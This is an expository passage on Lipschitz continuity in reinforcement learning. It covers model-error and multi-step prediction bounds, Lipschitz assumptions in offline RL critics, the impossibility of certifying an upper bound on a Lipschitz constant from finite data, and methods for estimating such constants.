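Δ is now the hard term to bound, because it covers the model's error at every state and action, including those missing from the data. Suppose the model fits its data exactly, and both the model and the real dynamics have Lipschitz constant 1 in state and action together. At a distance x from the nearest data point, a prediction can be off by up to 2x, because the model and the real dynamics can each change by x in opposite directions. Guaranteeing Δ = 0.001 therefore requires a data point within 0.0005 of every state-action pair. If these pairs fill a six-dimensional unit cube and distance is measured in the maximum metric, that takes 10¹⁸ points.

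### Predictions many steps ahead

An agent that plans with a model usually feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next one. Asadi and colleagues bound how far the prediction can drift from reality after n steps with the same actions:

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most K and adds a new error of at most Δ. K can be the Lipschitz constant of either the model's dynamics or the environment's, whichever is smaller. With Δ = 0.001, the gap after 100 steps is at most 0.01 for K = 0.9, 0.1 for K = 1 and 138 for K = 1.1.

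The formula seems to favour models with very small constants, but such models may be unable to fit the environment. Suppose the real dynamics carry two states from a distance d apart to L_P · d apart, while the model can separate them by at most K · d. The model's errors at the two states must together make up the difference, so

Δ ≥ (L_P − K) · d / 2

If L_P is 1.1, K is 1 and d is 0.1, the one-step error is at least 0.005 at one of the two states. Lowering K slows the growth of errors but can make each new error larger.

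Asadi and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in two control tasks, CartPole and a pendulum. They trained neural-network models on 15,000 and 10,000 recorded transitions and kept the weights below a limit k, which also limits the model's Lipschitz constant. On CartPole they trained 20 models for each k and chose the one with the median validation error. They trained a policy inside the model and tested it on the actual task. An intermediate k gave the best policies on both tasks. This agrees with the theory, but limiting weights also reduces overfitting, which would improve a model even if errors did not compound.

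Another of their experiments tested whether Wasserstein distance is the right way to measure model error. They generated 100,000 random ten-state environments, each with a random model, and compared the model's error with the resulting error in value. Wasserstein error predicted value error better than two common alternatives when each state's reward was its position in the list, so that nearby states had similar values, but it had no advantage when rewards were random. The bound explains this, because random rewards make values differ sharply between neighbouring states, so how far a prediction misses hardly matters.

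### Distances between learned representations

For an agent that sees only images, the distance between two images in raw pixels is a poor guide to their difference in value. An Atari frame contains 33,600 pixels, but the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. In DeepMDP, Gelada and colleagues train an encoder φ, which compresses each observation into a short vector, together with a model that predicts the reward and the next vector.

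The model-error bound carries over, with distances measured between vectors. Let e be the largest error in predicted reward and Δ the largest Wasserstein error in the predicted next vector. For any policy that chooses actions from the vector alone,

|Q(s, a) − Q_M(φ(s), a)| ≤ (e + γ L_M Δ) / (1 − γ)

where Q_M is the policy's Q-function in the model and L_M is the Lipschitz constant of its value functions there. The real values may change abruptly between similar images, as long as the encoder places those images far apart. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

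Gelada and colleagues also show that if the vectors of two observations are a distance x apart, their real Q-values for the same action differ by at most L_M · x plus twice the bound above. If both model errors are zero, the encoder gives the same vector only to observations with the same value.

A small transition error Δ does not by itself make the bound small. If the encoder shrinks all vectors to a tenth of their length and the model shrinks its predictions to match, Δ falls to a tenth of its value, but L_M becomes ten times larger and the bound stays the same. Anyone who reports Δ as a measure of model quality therefore has to report L_M too.

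Nobody can measure the largest errors over all possible observations. Gelada and colleagues prove a version that uses average errors over the states and actions the policy visits, but it limits only the average error in value. In their Atari experiments, training a DeepMDP alongside an ordinary agent greatly improved scores, which supports the learned representation but does not show how large L_M was.

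### Policies that exploit the simulator

An agent trained in a model looks for high predicted returns, and it often finds them where the model is too optimistic. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* therefore proposes training the model to minimise the largest gap, over all policies of interest, between real and simulated return. Searching over policies directly is expensive, so the paper bounds the gap by

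γ · L_v · κ · (average Wasserstein error on the data)

where L_v is a Lipschitz constant that holds for the value functions of all these policies in the model. The coverage constant κ is the largest ratio of a policy's discounted visits to a state-action pair to that pair's share of the data. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so κ is at least 100 when γ is 0.99. If some policy can reach a region that is absent from the data, κ is infinite and, in the paper's words, "the guarantee is void".

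Assuming a single L_v for all policies is much stronger than assuming that the optimal value function is Lipschitz, though the paper calls it standard. In the third section's clipped example, the best policy's value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the value function of the policy that multiplies the state by 1.1 has an infinite constant. Including that policy makes L_v infinite, and nothing in a search for the worst policy rules it out. The theorem assumes only that the expected value of the next state is Lipschitz, which noise can make true, but the proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the value function.

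The alternative is a total variation bound, which needs no Lipschitz constant. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times the largest total variation error. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic model that predicts the next state even slightly wrong has a total variation error of 1, so the bound is 10,000, although values can only range from 0 to 100.

The paper also shows how to look for a model's weak points by training an agent in the real environment to maximize the model's one-step Wasserstein error instead of the usual reward. The gap between real and simulated return is at most γ · L_v times the largest discounted sum of this error that any policy can collect. If the error is at most Δ everywhere, that sum is at most Δ/(1 − γ), which gives the earlier bound.

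The new bound can be much smaller when large errors are hard to revisit. Suppose the model's error is 0.1 in one place that an agent can pass through only once, and 0.001 everywhere else. The highest return is about 0.2, so with L_v = 100 the gap is at most about 20. The earlier bound, which uses the largest error at every step, gives 990.

The search does not require L_v, because multiplying all the errors by the same constant does not change which policy accumulates the most error. L_v is needed only to convert the result into a limit on returns. In continuous control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for returns.

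### Choosing actions missing from the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without trying new actions. The policy may still choose actions that are not in the dataset, and the learned Q-function, or critic, may overestimate their values. Some methods avoid this by using only recorded actions in their training targets, but then they cannot find better actions nearby.

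Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise. Their training target is

r + γ [ λ · max over nearby actions + (1 − λ) · max over recorded actions ]

where both maxima are of the learned Q at the next state. Every nearby action lies within a distance ε of a recorded one, and λ sets how much weight the nearby actions receive.

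They assume that the learned Q changes by at most L_Q per unit of distance between actions. The best nearby action can then look better than the best recorded one by at most L_Q · ε. This excess enters each target with weight γλ, and bootstrapping adds up the excesses from later steps. The learned value at a recorded pair is therefore never below the value from training on recorded actions alone, and exceeds it by at most

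γ λ L_Q ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.5 when L_Q is 1 and about 248 when L_Q is 100. The theorem compares the learned values with values trained only on recorded actions, not with the true values. Mao and colleagues regard the values trained on recorded actions as relatively accurate because that training never queries an untried action, but the limit does not account for any errors in them.

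The paper's other theorems need stronger conditions. One limits how much worse the final policy can be than the optimal one, assuming that the probability of each next state changes smoothly with the action. Deterministic dynamics generally violate this assumption, and the simulated robots in the paper's benchmark move deterministically. Another theorem describes how an update at a recorded action changes Q at a nearby action. The constant in its proof is proportional to the number of states, so it is infinite when states are continuous.

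The method scored a total of 1,183 on 15 robot-locomotion datasets, compared with 1,041 for the best of nine other methods. It performed best with a moderate λ. When λ was larger, the learned values grew and sometimes diverged. Actions are bounded, so ε is too, and a fixed L_Q would have kept the values finite under the theorem's exact updates. So either the critic's slopes grew without limit during training, or the practical algorithm departed too far from those updates.

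### Lipschitz critics in recent offline methods

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train two critics. One predicts reward, and the other predicts the worst safety violation ahead, with values of zero or below counting as safe. In states that seem safe, training moves the proposed action towards higher predicted reward but penalises its squared distance from the recorded action a. At the best compromise, the proposed action is

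a + (η/2) · (gradient of the reward critic)

where η is a step size. If the reward critic has Lipschitz constant A in the action and the safety critic has constant B, the action moves by at most ηA/2. The predicted violation therefore rises by at most ηAB/2.

This does not guarantee that the new action is safe. If B is 100 and the action may move by 0.1, the predicted violation may rise by 10, from −1 (the value for no danger) to 9. The true safety value is also discontinuous. The paper assigns −1 to safe states and 25 to violations, so in a deterministic environment the worst future value jumps from −1 to 25 wherever a small change of action makes a violation unavoidable. The prediction of a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 100 can rise that far only over a distance of at least 0.26. If the prediction stays at −1 up to the boundary, the critic classifies actions up to 0.01 beyond it as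 safe.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover the training targets but not the actions the finished policy takes. In tests, the policy stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks. That limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet it despite some violations.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the critic is Lipschitz in the action, but its proof never uses the assumption. The performance bound contains the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the model's error and the error rate of a detector for unfamiliar actions, but not the critic's Lipschitz constant.

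Smoothness would also matter when the method evaluates unfamiliar actions. When the policy proposes one, a learned model predicts the next state, and the algorithm compares that state's value with the value of the state predicted after the best familiar action. If the first value is higher and its state looks familiar, the action earns a bonus equal to the difference. An error of Δ in each predicted state can change this bonus by up to 2Δ times the value network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, which the paper does not bound. For Δ = 0.001, the change is at most 0.2 if the constant is 100, but could be 20 if it is 10,000.

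### Do neural networks satisfy the assumption easily?

Mao and colleagues write that neural networks or linear models can satisfy their assumption about Q "relatively easily". They cite a method that enforces Lipschitz continuity during training, but their own algorithm does not enforce it. The claim is literally true because a standard network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the overestimation bound depends on the constant's size. A network with three layers that each stretch distances by up to 10 can have a constant as high as 1,000. With the earlier values of γ, λ and ε, the bound is then 2,475 on a scale of 100.

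A constant small enough to make the bound useful would defeat much of the method's purpose. With the same settings, limiting overestimation to 1 requires L_Q to be at most about 0.4. The critic could then assign an action 0.1 away from a recorded one a value at most 0.04 higher, even when the untried action is much better.

The theorem also requires a single L_Q that bounds the Lipschitz constants of all the networks in a training run. Each network's constant is finite, but the constants can keep growing from one update to the next.

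The critic's errors away from the data depend on the Lipschitz constant of the true Q-function as well as on L_Q, so a small L_Q does not make the critic accurate. Enforcing a small constant on the critic can even guarantee a large error. Suppose a car is driving beside a cliff. The recorded action, steering straight ahead, is worth 50. Steering 0.1 to the right, which is not in the data, takes the car over the edge and is worth −50. If the critic is exact at the recorded action and its constant is at most 10, it must rate driving over the cliff at 49 or higher.

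## Why finite data cannot certify an upper bound

The cones and covers of the earlier sections all need a number L that is at least as large as the true constant L*. Samples cannot provide such an upper bound because, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, V could be very steep over very short distances. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) needs a Lipschitz constant as prior knowledge and suggests estimating it from sample slopes, but such an estimate can be too small. Two functions are enough to prove this.

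### Two functions that look the same

The flat function is 0 everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The tent function is also 0 except on a subinterval of width 0.002, where it rises to 0.1 with slope 100 and falls back to 0 at the same rate. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 100.

If we draw 100 points uniformly at random and observe the exact value at each, a single point misses the tent with probability 0.998, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.998^100, or about 0.82. When they all miss, the data are 100 zeros, the same as for the flat function.

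Suppose a test of any design uses the data to accept or reject the claim that the constant is at most 1, and accepts this claim for the flat function 95% of the time. If we run the test on both functions with the same random points, the results can differ only if a point lands in the tent, which happens 18% of the time. The test must therefore accept the claim for the tent function at least 77% of the time, even though that function's true constant is 100.

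Computing an upper limit instead of testing a fixed one doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm turns the data into a number U that is at least L* with probability 95%, whatever the function. A tent of fixed height 0.1 gets narrower as its slope s increases. For each such tent, U must be at least s in 95% of samples. On the flat function, the share of samples in which U is at least s must then be at least 95% minus the share that would have hit the tent.

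| Slope of the tent | Width | Chance that 100 points miss it | How often U must reach this slope on the flat function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 82% | at least 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 98% | at least 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 99.8% | at least 94.8% |

Continuing the table shows that a valid upper limit U exists, but it must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even though the function is flat.

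Choosing the points more cleverly helps little. The interval fits 500 separate tents of width 0.002, and 100 points can land in at most 100 of them. At least one of the 500 therefore has no more than a 20% chance of being hit, even if the algorithm chooses each point after seeing the earlier values. Measuring gradients doesn't help either, because the gradient is 0 outside the tent.

*Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) contains a related result for convex functions, which cannot have tents. For any T fixed query points in more than T dimensions, it constructs two smooth convex functions whose values and derivatives all agree at every query point. However, the largest C-Lipschitz function below the first, for a given constant C, differs at the centre of the domain from the largest C-Lipschitz function below the second.

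Tents are even harder to find in higher dimensions. On the six-dimensional unit cube with the maximum metric, a tent of height 0.1 and slope 100 occupies a cube with sides of 0.002. Its share of the volume is 0.002⁶, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A simulator that computes values at a million random points per second would take about 500 years, on average, to sample a point inside the tent.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

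When the observed values are exact, every sample slope is a lower bound on L*. If two states 0.01 apart have values that differ by 2, then L* is at least 200, and no later observation can change that. The data cannot prove that L* is also at most 200, because that claim covers every pair of states and almost all pairs are unobserved.

Finite data can't prove that L* is infinite either, because every sample slope is finite. In the river example, where V jumps by 0.1 near the goal, 100 random positions typically give a slope of about 3 across that jump, and 10,000 positions give about 300. The growth suggests a jump, but a steep enough ramp would give the same slopes.

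Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found this asymmetry in many statistical problems. For example, data can support the statement, with 95% confidence, that an unknown probability density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because another peak may be too small to detect. To get the lower bound, Donoho takes all distributions close enough to the data that the true one is among them with 95% confidence, and finds the fewest peaks that any of them has.

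This argument works for quantities, such as L*, that a tiny change in the function can raise a lot but cannot lower much. If V is constant, adding a tent with slope 100 raises L* from 0 to 100, even if the tent is too narrow for the data to detect. But if two states 0.01 apart have values that differ by 2, changing V by at most 0.1 everywhere leaves a difference of at least 1.8, so L* is still at least 180.

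*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) constructs a lower confidence bound on L* from noisy data, although its title mentions an upper one. A simulator produces several outputs at each sampled input, normally distributed around the true value. For a candidate constant λ, the method finds the function with Lipschitz constant at most λ that best fits the average outputs, then adds up that function's errors at the sampled inputs in units of the estimated noise.

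If L* is at most λ, the true function is one of the candidates, so the best fit's total error is no larger than the true function's. The true function's total error follows a known distribution, and the method rejects λ if the best fit's total error exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution. The smallest λ not rejected is therefore at most L* with probability at least 95%.

As the number of random inputs grows, this bound converges to L*. If λ is too small, every candidate function is wrong on some set of inputs, and the errors accumulate as more samples fall in that set. This is consistent with the two-function argument, because a large enough sample will detect any given tent. About 1,500 points are enough to detect the tent of slope 100 with probability 95%, while the tent of slope 10,000 requires about 150,000. Someone who doesn't know the slope therefore can't tell how many points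 are enough.

Keslin also suggests that a lower confidence level makes the bound exceed L* more often, so it can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. But at any confidence level, the bound is at most the steepest slope between the averaged outputs, which is close to 0 if the sample misses the tent and the noise is small.

The method needs outputs that are correct on average. Complete returns from a simulator are, for a fixed policy. Bootstrapped targets generally aren't, so even a lower bound computed from them may be too high.

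### Error bars have the same problem

An engineer may only want an error bar for V at one state, not L* itself. Suppose an interval must contain the value at 0.5 with 95% probability for every function whose constant is at most 100. That value could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, at the tip of an upward or downward tent that 100 random points miss at least 82% of the time. Subtracting the chance of hitting the tent, at most 18%, from 95% as before shows that the interval computed for the flat function must contain each of these values at least 77% of the time. Its average length is therefore at least 0.77 × 0.2, about 0.15. If the engineer knew that the constant was at most 1, an interval about 0.01 long would typically be enough.

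*On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Low, 1997) proves a general version of this for noisy data. A confidence interval that has to be valid for a whole class of functions can't be much shorter when the true function is smoother than the class requires. The estimate may well be more accurate for a smoother function, but Low remarks that it may be impossible to tell from the data how accurate it is.

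Confidence bands that cover a whole curve have the same limitation. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2006) shows that bands cannot adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness except under very restrictive assumptions. *Adaptive Confidence Bands for Nonparametric Regression Functions* (Cai, Low and Ma, 2012) obtains adaptive bands by allowing the function to leave the band on a small set of points, where an undetected tent would be.

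Low notes that monotone functions are an exception, because they cannot have tents. In the round room, V can only fall as the robot moves away from the charger. If V is −1.45 at one metre and −4.52 at two, then at 1.5 metres it lies between those values. That interval is only slightly wider than the one that required knowing L* = 5.70. Monotonicity does not give an upper bound on L*, however, because a monotone function can still drop arbitrarily steeply between two data points.

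Economists have a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a scholarship by comparing students just above and just below the qualifying score. Their confidence intervals require an upper bound on how sharply the outcome curves near that score. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) derives a lower confidence bound on the curvature by measuring how far the middle of three points lies from the line through the other two. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) concludes that researchers have to choose the upper bound themselves, because the intervals lose their guarantee if the bound comes from the data. *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes rules of thumb, such as doubling the largest curvature of a fitted quadratic, but recommends combining them with other approaches in a sensitivity analysis.

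A further assumption can make an upper bound possible. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) assumes a limit M on the second derivatives. In one dimension, the gradient somewhere between two neighbouring data points equals the slope of the line joining them. If the points are h apart, the gradient anywhere else between them differs from that slope by at most M · h. So if the data include both ends of the interval, L* is at most the steepest slope between neighbours plus M · h. The limit on second derivatives rules out the tent, because the tent's slope switches from 100 to −100 at the tip. But the engineer has to know M, and finite data can't give an upper bound on M either.

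The formula L_r / (1 − γL_P) also doesn't guarantee an upper bound when L_r and L_P come from data, since the reward function too can rise and fall steeply between samples. It does give an upper bound if the engineer can derive both constants from another source, such as the code that defines the reward and the equations of motion.

### Testing whether a function is mostly Lipschitz

Samples are enough for an easier task, testing whether a function is Lipschitz on most inputs. *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (Jha and Raskhodnikova, 2011) began the study of this problem. It considers functions on finite sets of points and calls a function ε-far from Lipschitz if making it Lipschitz would require changing at least a fraction ε of its values. The paper's tester accepts every function with constant at most 1 and rejects every ε-far function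 with probability at least ⅔. It may accept or reject functions in between.

When inputs are strings of d zeros and ones, the tester mainly picks random pairs of strings that differ in one position and checks whether the function's values on them differ by more than 1. Jha and Raskhodnikova prove that a function that is far from Lipschitz has many such pairs, so a modest number of checks will probably find one.

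This takes far fewer samples than covering the space. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a tester whose query count is proportional to n · log k / ε for an n-dimensional grid with k points along each dimension. For the earlier six-dimensional grid with 50 points along each edge, n · log₂ k is only about 34.

However, the tester can overlook tents. On a grid of 100,000 points from 0 to 1, about 200 points lie in the tent of slope 100, so changing 0.2% of the values makes the function flat. A tester with ε = 1% may accept it. Setting ε to 0.1% would catch this tent with probability at least ⅔, but that guarantee would not cover a tent ten times narrower. On a coarser grid, the whole tent could fit between two neighbouring points, and then no test on the grid could find it.

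The number of queries needed also depends on the distribution of inputs. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) measures the fraction of bad inputs under an arbitrary distribution instead of the uniform one. If the coordinates are independent, a number of queries proportional to d is enough. For arbitrary distributions, the paper proves that the number must grow exponentially with d. The states a robot visits are closer to the harder case because its joint angles and velocities depend strongly on one another.

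They also study a tester that must accept nearly Lipschitz functions. This tolerance is necessary for learned or noisy values, since a few small errors would otherwise be grounds for rejection. Their tester is the first to do better than brute force for real-valued functions of d bits, but the number of queries it needs still grows roughly exponentially in √d.

### A rare spike and a policy that looks for it

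A spike too rare to appear in the data does little harm if the engineer wants a small average error on states drawn in the same way as the data, for example when estimating the average return of a fixed policy. The tent of slope 100 adds only 0.0001 to the average error of a network that predicts 0 everywhere.

A policy that chooses where to go can often visit regions that random sampling would almost never hit. Suppose a robot must plug itself into a charger, and its pose has three position coordinates and three angles. If the plug fits only when each coordinate is within a thousandth of its range of the correct value, successful poses make up about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all poses, the same share as the six-dimensional tent. Random poses would practically never include one, but a well-trained robot reaches one in every episode. The value function rises steeply there because success is valuable.

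Finding a function's maximum can depend entirely on sampling a region that hardly affects its average. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to prove how many samples an optimiser needs. The proof uses a function that is flat except for a narrow cone in one of many cells. Samples from a cell without the cone rule out only that cell, so the optimiser has to keep searching the others.

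Narrow dips in the value function can be just as important. A robot that learns to take the shortest route will pass close to corners, where a few millimetres separate a safe pass from a collision. If the data contain no collisions, nothing in them trains the network to predict lower values there or the policy to stay farther from the corners.

Spikes in the network's own predictions are easier to deal with than spikes in the true value function, because the engineer controls only the learned function. The engineer can make that function Lipschitz everywhere, as Lange and colleagues do in their 2026 work on learning Lipschitz functions.

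### If the steepest observed slope were correct

Suppose the largest sample slope happens to equal L*. In *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, Regier and Stark (2013) ask how many more observations could be needed even then. An emulator is a fast approximation of a slow computer model, trained on a limited number of runs. A value network trained on simulated returns serves a similar purpose.

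The largest slope in a sample can be far below the true Lipschitz constant. One test function gives the flow of water through a borehole from eight inputs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its formula implies that the true constant is between 944 and 1,200 in the maximum metric. The largest slope among 1,000 points spread across the cube was 367. Placing the points in 100 tight clusters, which measures local slopes better, gave 576.

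They then assume that 576 is correct and construct a worst-case function that fits the data. From each observed value, the function changes at the steepest permitted slope until it reaches a common level, and it stays at that level everywhere else. Where the function is flat, a new observation guarantees an accuracy of ε only within a distance of ε/576. Dividing the volume of the flat region by the volume that one observation covers gives a lower bound on the number of further observations needed.

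With 273 observations of the borehole function, the flat region makes up at least 76% of the cube. An accuracy of 100 could then require at least 3,598 more observations, and an accuracy of 10 at least 3.59 × 10¹¹ more. With the true constant, the count for an accuracy of 10 would be at least 50 times larger, because the count grows with the eighth power of the constant.

High dimension alone does not make a function hard to emulate. Regier and Stark also consider a cone in 21 dimensions, whose value at each point is the distance from the centre of the cube. Observing it at 43 well-chosen points limits the worst-case error of the best emulator to a quarter of the Lipschitz constant. The observed values differ by as much as the constant allows, which leaves the function little room to vary between those points. In one dimension, a function with constant 1 that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance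 of 1 has to be a straight line.

The paper's main application is the Community Atmosphere Model, a climate simulator with 21 adjustable parameters. The data are 1,154 runs, each of which took several days on a supercomputer. The output is the average heat radiation that leaves the Earth, about 233 on the paper's scale, and the largest sample slope is 34.68. Even if this is the true Lipschitz constant, the best possible emulator could be wrong by 20.95 at one corner of the parameter space. With the same constant, a single run at the centre would have given a better worst-case guarantee than all 1,154 runs, because it would have limited the error everywhere to half the constant, or 17.34.

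A 21-dimensional cube has about two million corners. Halving the cube along every dimension gives each corner its own smaller cube. Most of these smaller cubes contain no run, and the original cube's corner in an empty one is at least half a unit from all the data. The guarantee is also weak away from the corners. With 95% confidence, the possible error exceeds about 12 over at least half of the parameter space.

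These figures may understate the possible error, because the true constant can't be smaller than 34.68 but may be larger. A large possible error is therefore a reliable warning, but a small one is reassuring only if the function is no steeper elsewhere than in the data.

Ordinary validation suggested much smaller errors. Regier and Stark trained a standard emulator, a Gaussian process, on 110 of the runs and tested it on the others. Its average error was 1.03 and its largest was 6.73. But many of the corners were far from every test run, so the test could not show how large the error was there.

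## Estimating the constant from samples

An engineer who cannot derive L* from the equations of a task still has to give the algorithm a number, and several methods estimate one from data. Finite data cannot rule out a steeper region between the samples, so each method adds an assumption about how the function behaves there. Most of these methods come from optimisation and control, where the engineer can usually measure the function directly. Nobody can measure a value function directly, so estimates of its constant are even less reliable.

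### Multiplying the largest slope

The oldest method, which Strongin proposed in 1973, takes the largest sample slope and multiplies it by a safety factor r:

L̂ = r · max |V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ)| / d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Huang (2023) states in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* that most estimators that do not assume a particular kind of function extend this formula. The factor r is large enough only if some pair of samples has a slope of at least L*/r. In the round room, the three measurements in the first section gave a largest slope of 3.44, and the true constant is 5.70. A factor of 1.5 would be too small and a factor of 2 large enough, but we couldn't tell this from the measurements alone. If a function is flat except for a narrow tent, and every sample misses the tent, the largest slope is 0 and no factor helps. A very large r is safer but requires many more grid points, because doubling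 L in six dimensions multiplies their number by 64.

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, round the largest slope up to the next number on a fixed list, such as the powers of 1.1. With t random points, they prove that the rounded number is at least L* with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2)

for even t. Here Γ is the probability that a random pair of points has a slope above the last number on the list before L*. For example, let V(s) = s² on the interval from 0 to 1. The slope between s and s′ is s + s′, so L* is 2. The powers of 1.1 on either side of 2 are 1.95 and 2.14. A random pair has a slope above 1.95 with probability 0.0013, so about 4,550 points are enough to get 2.14 with 95% probability. But this calculation used the formula for V. For an unknown function Γ is unknown too, so the engineer can't tell when there are enough points.

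Malherbe and Vayatis also prove that, for any function, random pairs become less informative as the dimension grows. The line joining two random points in a high-dimensional space is usually almost perpendicular to the direction in which V is steepest. Suppose V is linear in 17 dimensions, so equally steep everywhere, and the joining lines point in uniformly random directions. Then only about 3.5% of pairs have a slope above half the true constant L*, and about one pair in 2.7 million has a slope above 90% of it. The largest slope among 100 pairs is typically about 61% of L*.

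### Extrapolating from the distribution of slopes

Instead of choosing a safety factor, one can try to estimate the largest possible slope from the observed slopes. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, do this with extreme-value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest of many random draws. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* gives the steps for recorded transitions. The engineer draws n random pairs, records their largest slope, repeats this m times, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the m maxima. This distribution has a scale, a shape, and a location, which is the point above which no values occur. The fitted location is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

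The method works well for V(s) = s². The probability that a random pair has a slope above 2 − x is x²/2 for x up to 1, so the largest slope of 100 pairs stays below 2 − x with probability

(1 − x²/2)^100 ≈ exp(−50x²)

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with location 2. The largest of 100 slopes is typically about 1.88, and a good fit to many such maxima gives an estimated location of 2.

The extrapolation relies on the steepest part of the function following the same pattern as the rest. Suppose we add the previous section's tent, with slope 100 and width 0.002, to s². A random pair of points can give a slope above 50 only if one point is on the tent and the other is within about 0.002 of it, which happens in fewer than one pair in 50,000. Twenty batches of 100 pairs will probably contain no such slope, so the fitted location will probably be far below 100.

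*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that Wood and Zhang's estimate is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinite data. It also describes a variant that adds a confidence margin to overestimate the constant. Such a margin can compensate for random error in the fit, but not for a steep region that the samples missed.

In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) compute the slopes between all pairs of samples and estimate the density of these slopes by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each observed slope and averages the bumps. Their estimate of the constant is the largest slope at which this density is at least β, a small threshold that the user chooses. They do not assume a particular distribution, and they reject Strongin's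 factor, which they call "provably unreliable".

They tested the method on five functions of one variable with 100 or 500 samples, repeating each setting 100 times. With β at 0.01 or 0.0001, the method overestimated the constant for every function, on average by between 0.5% and 15%. They wanted overestimates because the controllers they design remain stable if the estimate is too high but may not if it is too low. They estimate the constant for the unknown part of a system's dynamics, not for its value function.

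The overestimates arise because each bump extends beyond the slope it represents. This adds a safety margin whose size depends on the bumps' width and on β. If the samples miss a tent on a flat function, all the bumps are centered at zero and the estimate is close to zero, as with Strongin's method.

Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that the region spanned by the data includes a place where it is as steep as anywhere. They then prove that n uniformly random samples in d dimensions contain a pair whose slope is at least (1 − δ)L* minus a constant times δ, with probability at least

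1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1))

where κ depends on the dimension. The proof requires one sample in each of two narrow cones on opposite sides of the steepest point, and both the length and the width of the cones shrink with δ. In six dimensions, halving δ therefore takes 2,048 times as many samples. The theorem limits how far the largest sample slope falls short of L*. It does not show that the kernel estimate exceeds L*.

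### What noise does to slopes

All these methods assume exact values. Suppose V is flat and we observe two independent returns, each with standard deviation 1, from states 0.01 apart. The difference between the returns has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing by the distance gives an estimated slope with a standard deviation of about 141, although the true slope is zero.

Noise inflates the estimate more as the number of samples grows, because the closest samples get closer together. Among 1,000 random states on an interval of length 1, the two closest are typically about a millionth apart, and noise alone gives a slope of more than a million between them. Averaging several returns from each state helps, but slowly. At a distance of 0.01, reducing the spurious slope from 141 to 1 takes 20,000 returns per state. Starting repeatedly from the same state is also usually possible only in a simulator.

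If the noise can never exceed a known size e, there is a simple correction. Novara and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and Calliess and colleagues later used it to predict unknown functions. Two errors can change the difference between two observations by at most 2e, so the method subtracts this amount before dividing:

L̂ = max (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2e) / d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where yᵢ is the observed value at sᵢ. If all the slopes come out negative, the estimate is 0. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that this estimate converges to L* as independent noisy samples fill the space, provided that e is exactly the largest possible error. They also point out that it never exceeds L* for any finite sample, because it subtracts the worst possible error from every pair. If e is too small, some noise remains and the estimate grows without limit as samples get closer together. If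 e is too large, the estimate stays too low.

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, extend the correction to errors in the measured states. If each state may be off by e_s, they add 2e_s to the distance in the denominator. They also apply a standard result from learning theory that (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) samples are enough to keep the share of violations below ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 samples. They conclude that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability.

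That conclusion does not follow, because an estimate can be far too small even when very few pairs violate it. On the flat function with a tent of slope 100, only about 0.04% of random pairs have a slope above 1. An estimate of 1 would therefore satisfy the guarantee even for ε = 0.1%, although it is a hundred times too small.

For returns, the correction can remove the signal along with the noise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns and values lie between 0 and 100. With no other information, an engineer has to set e to 100. Two returns differ by at most 100, so subtracting 200 leaves a negative number and the estimate is 0 for every data set.

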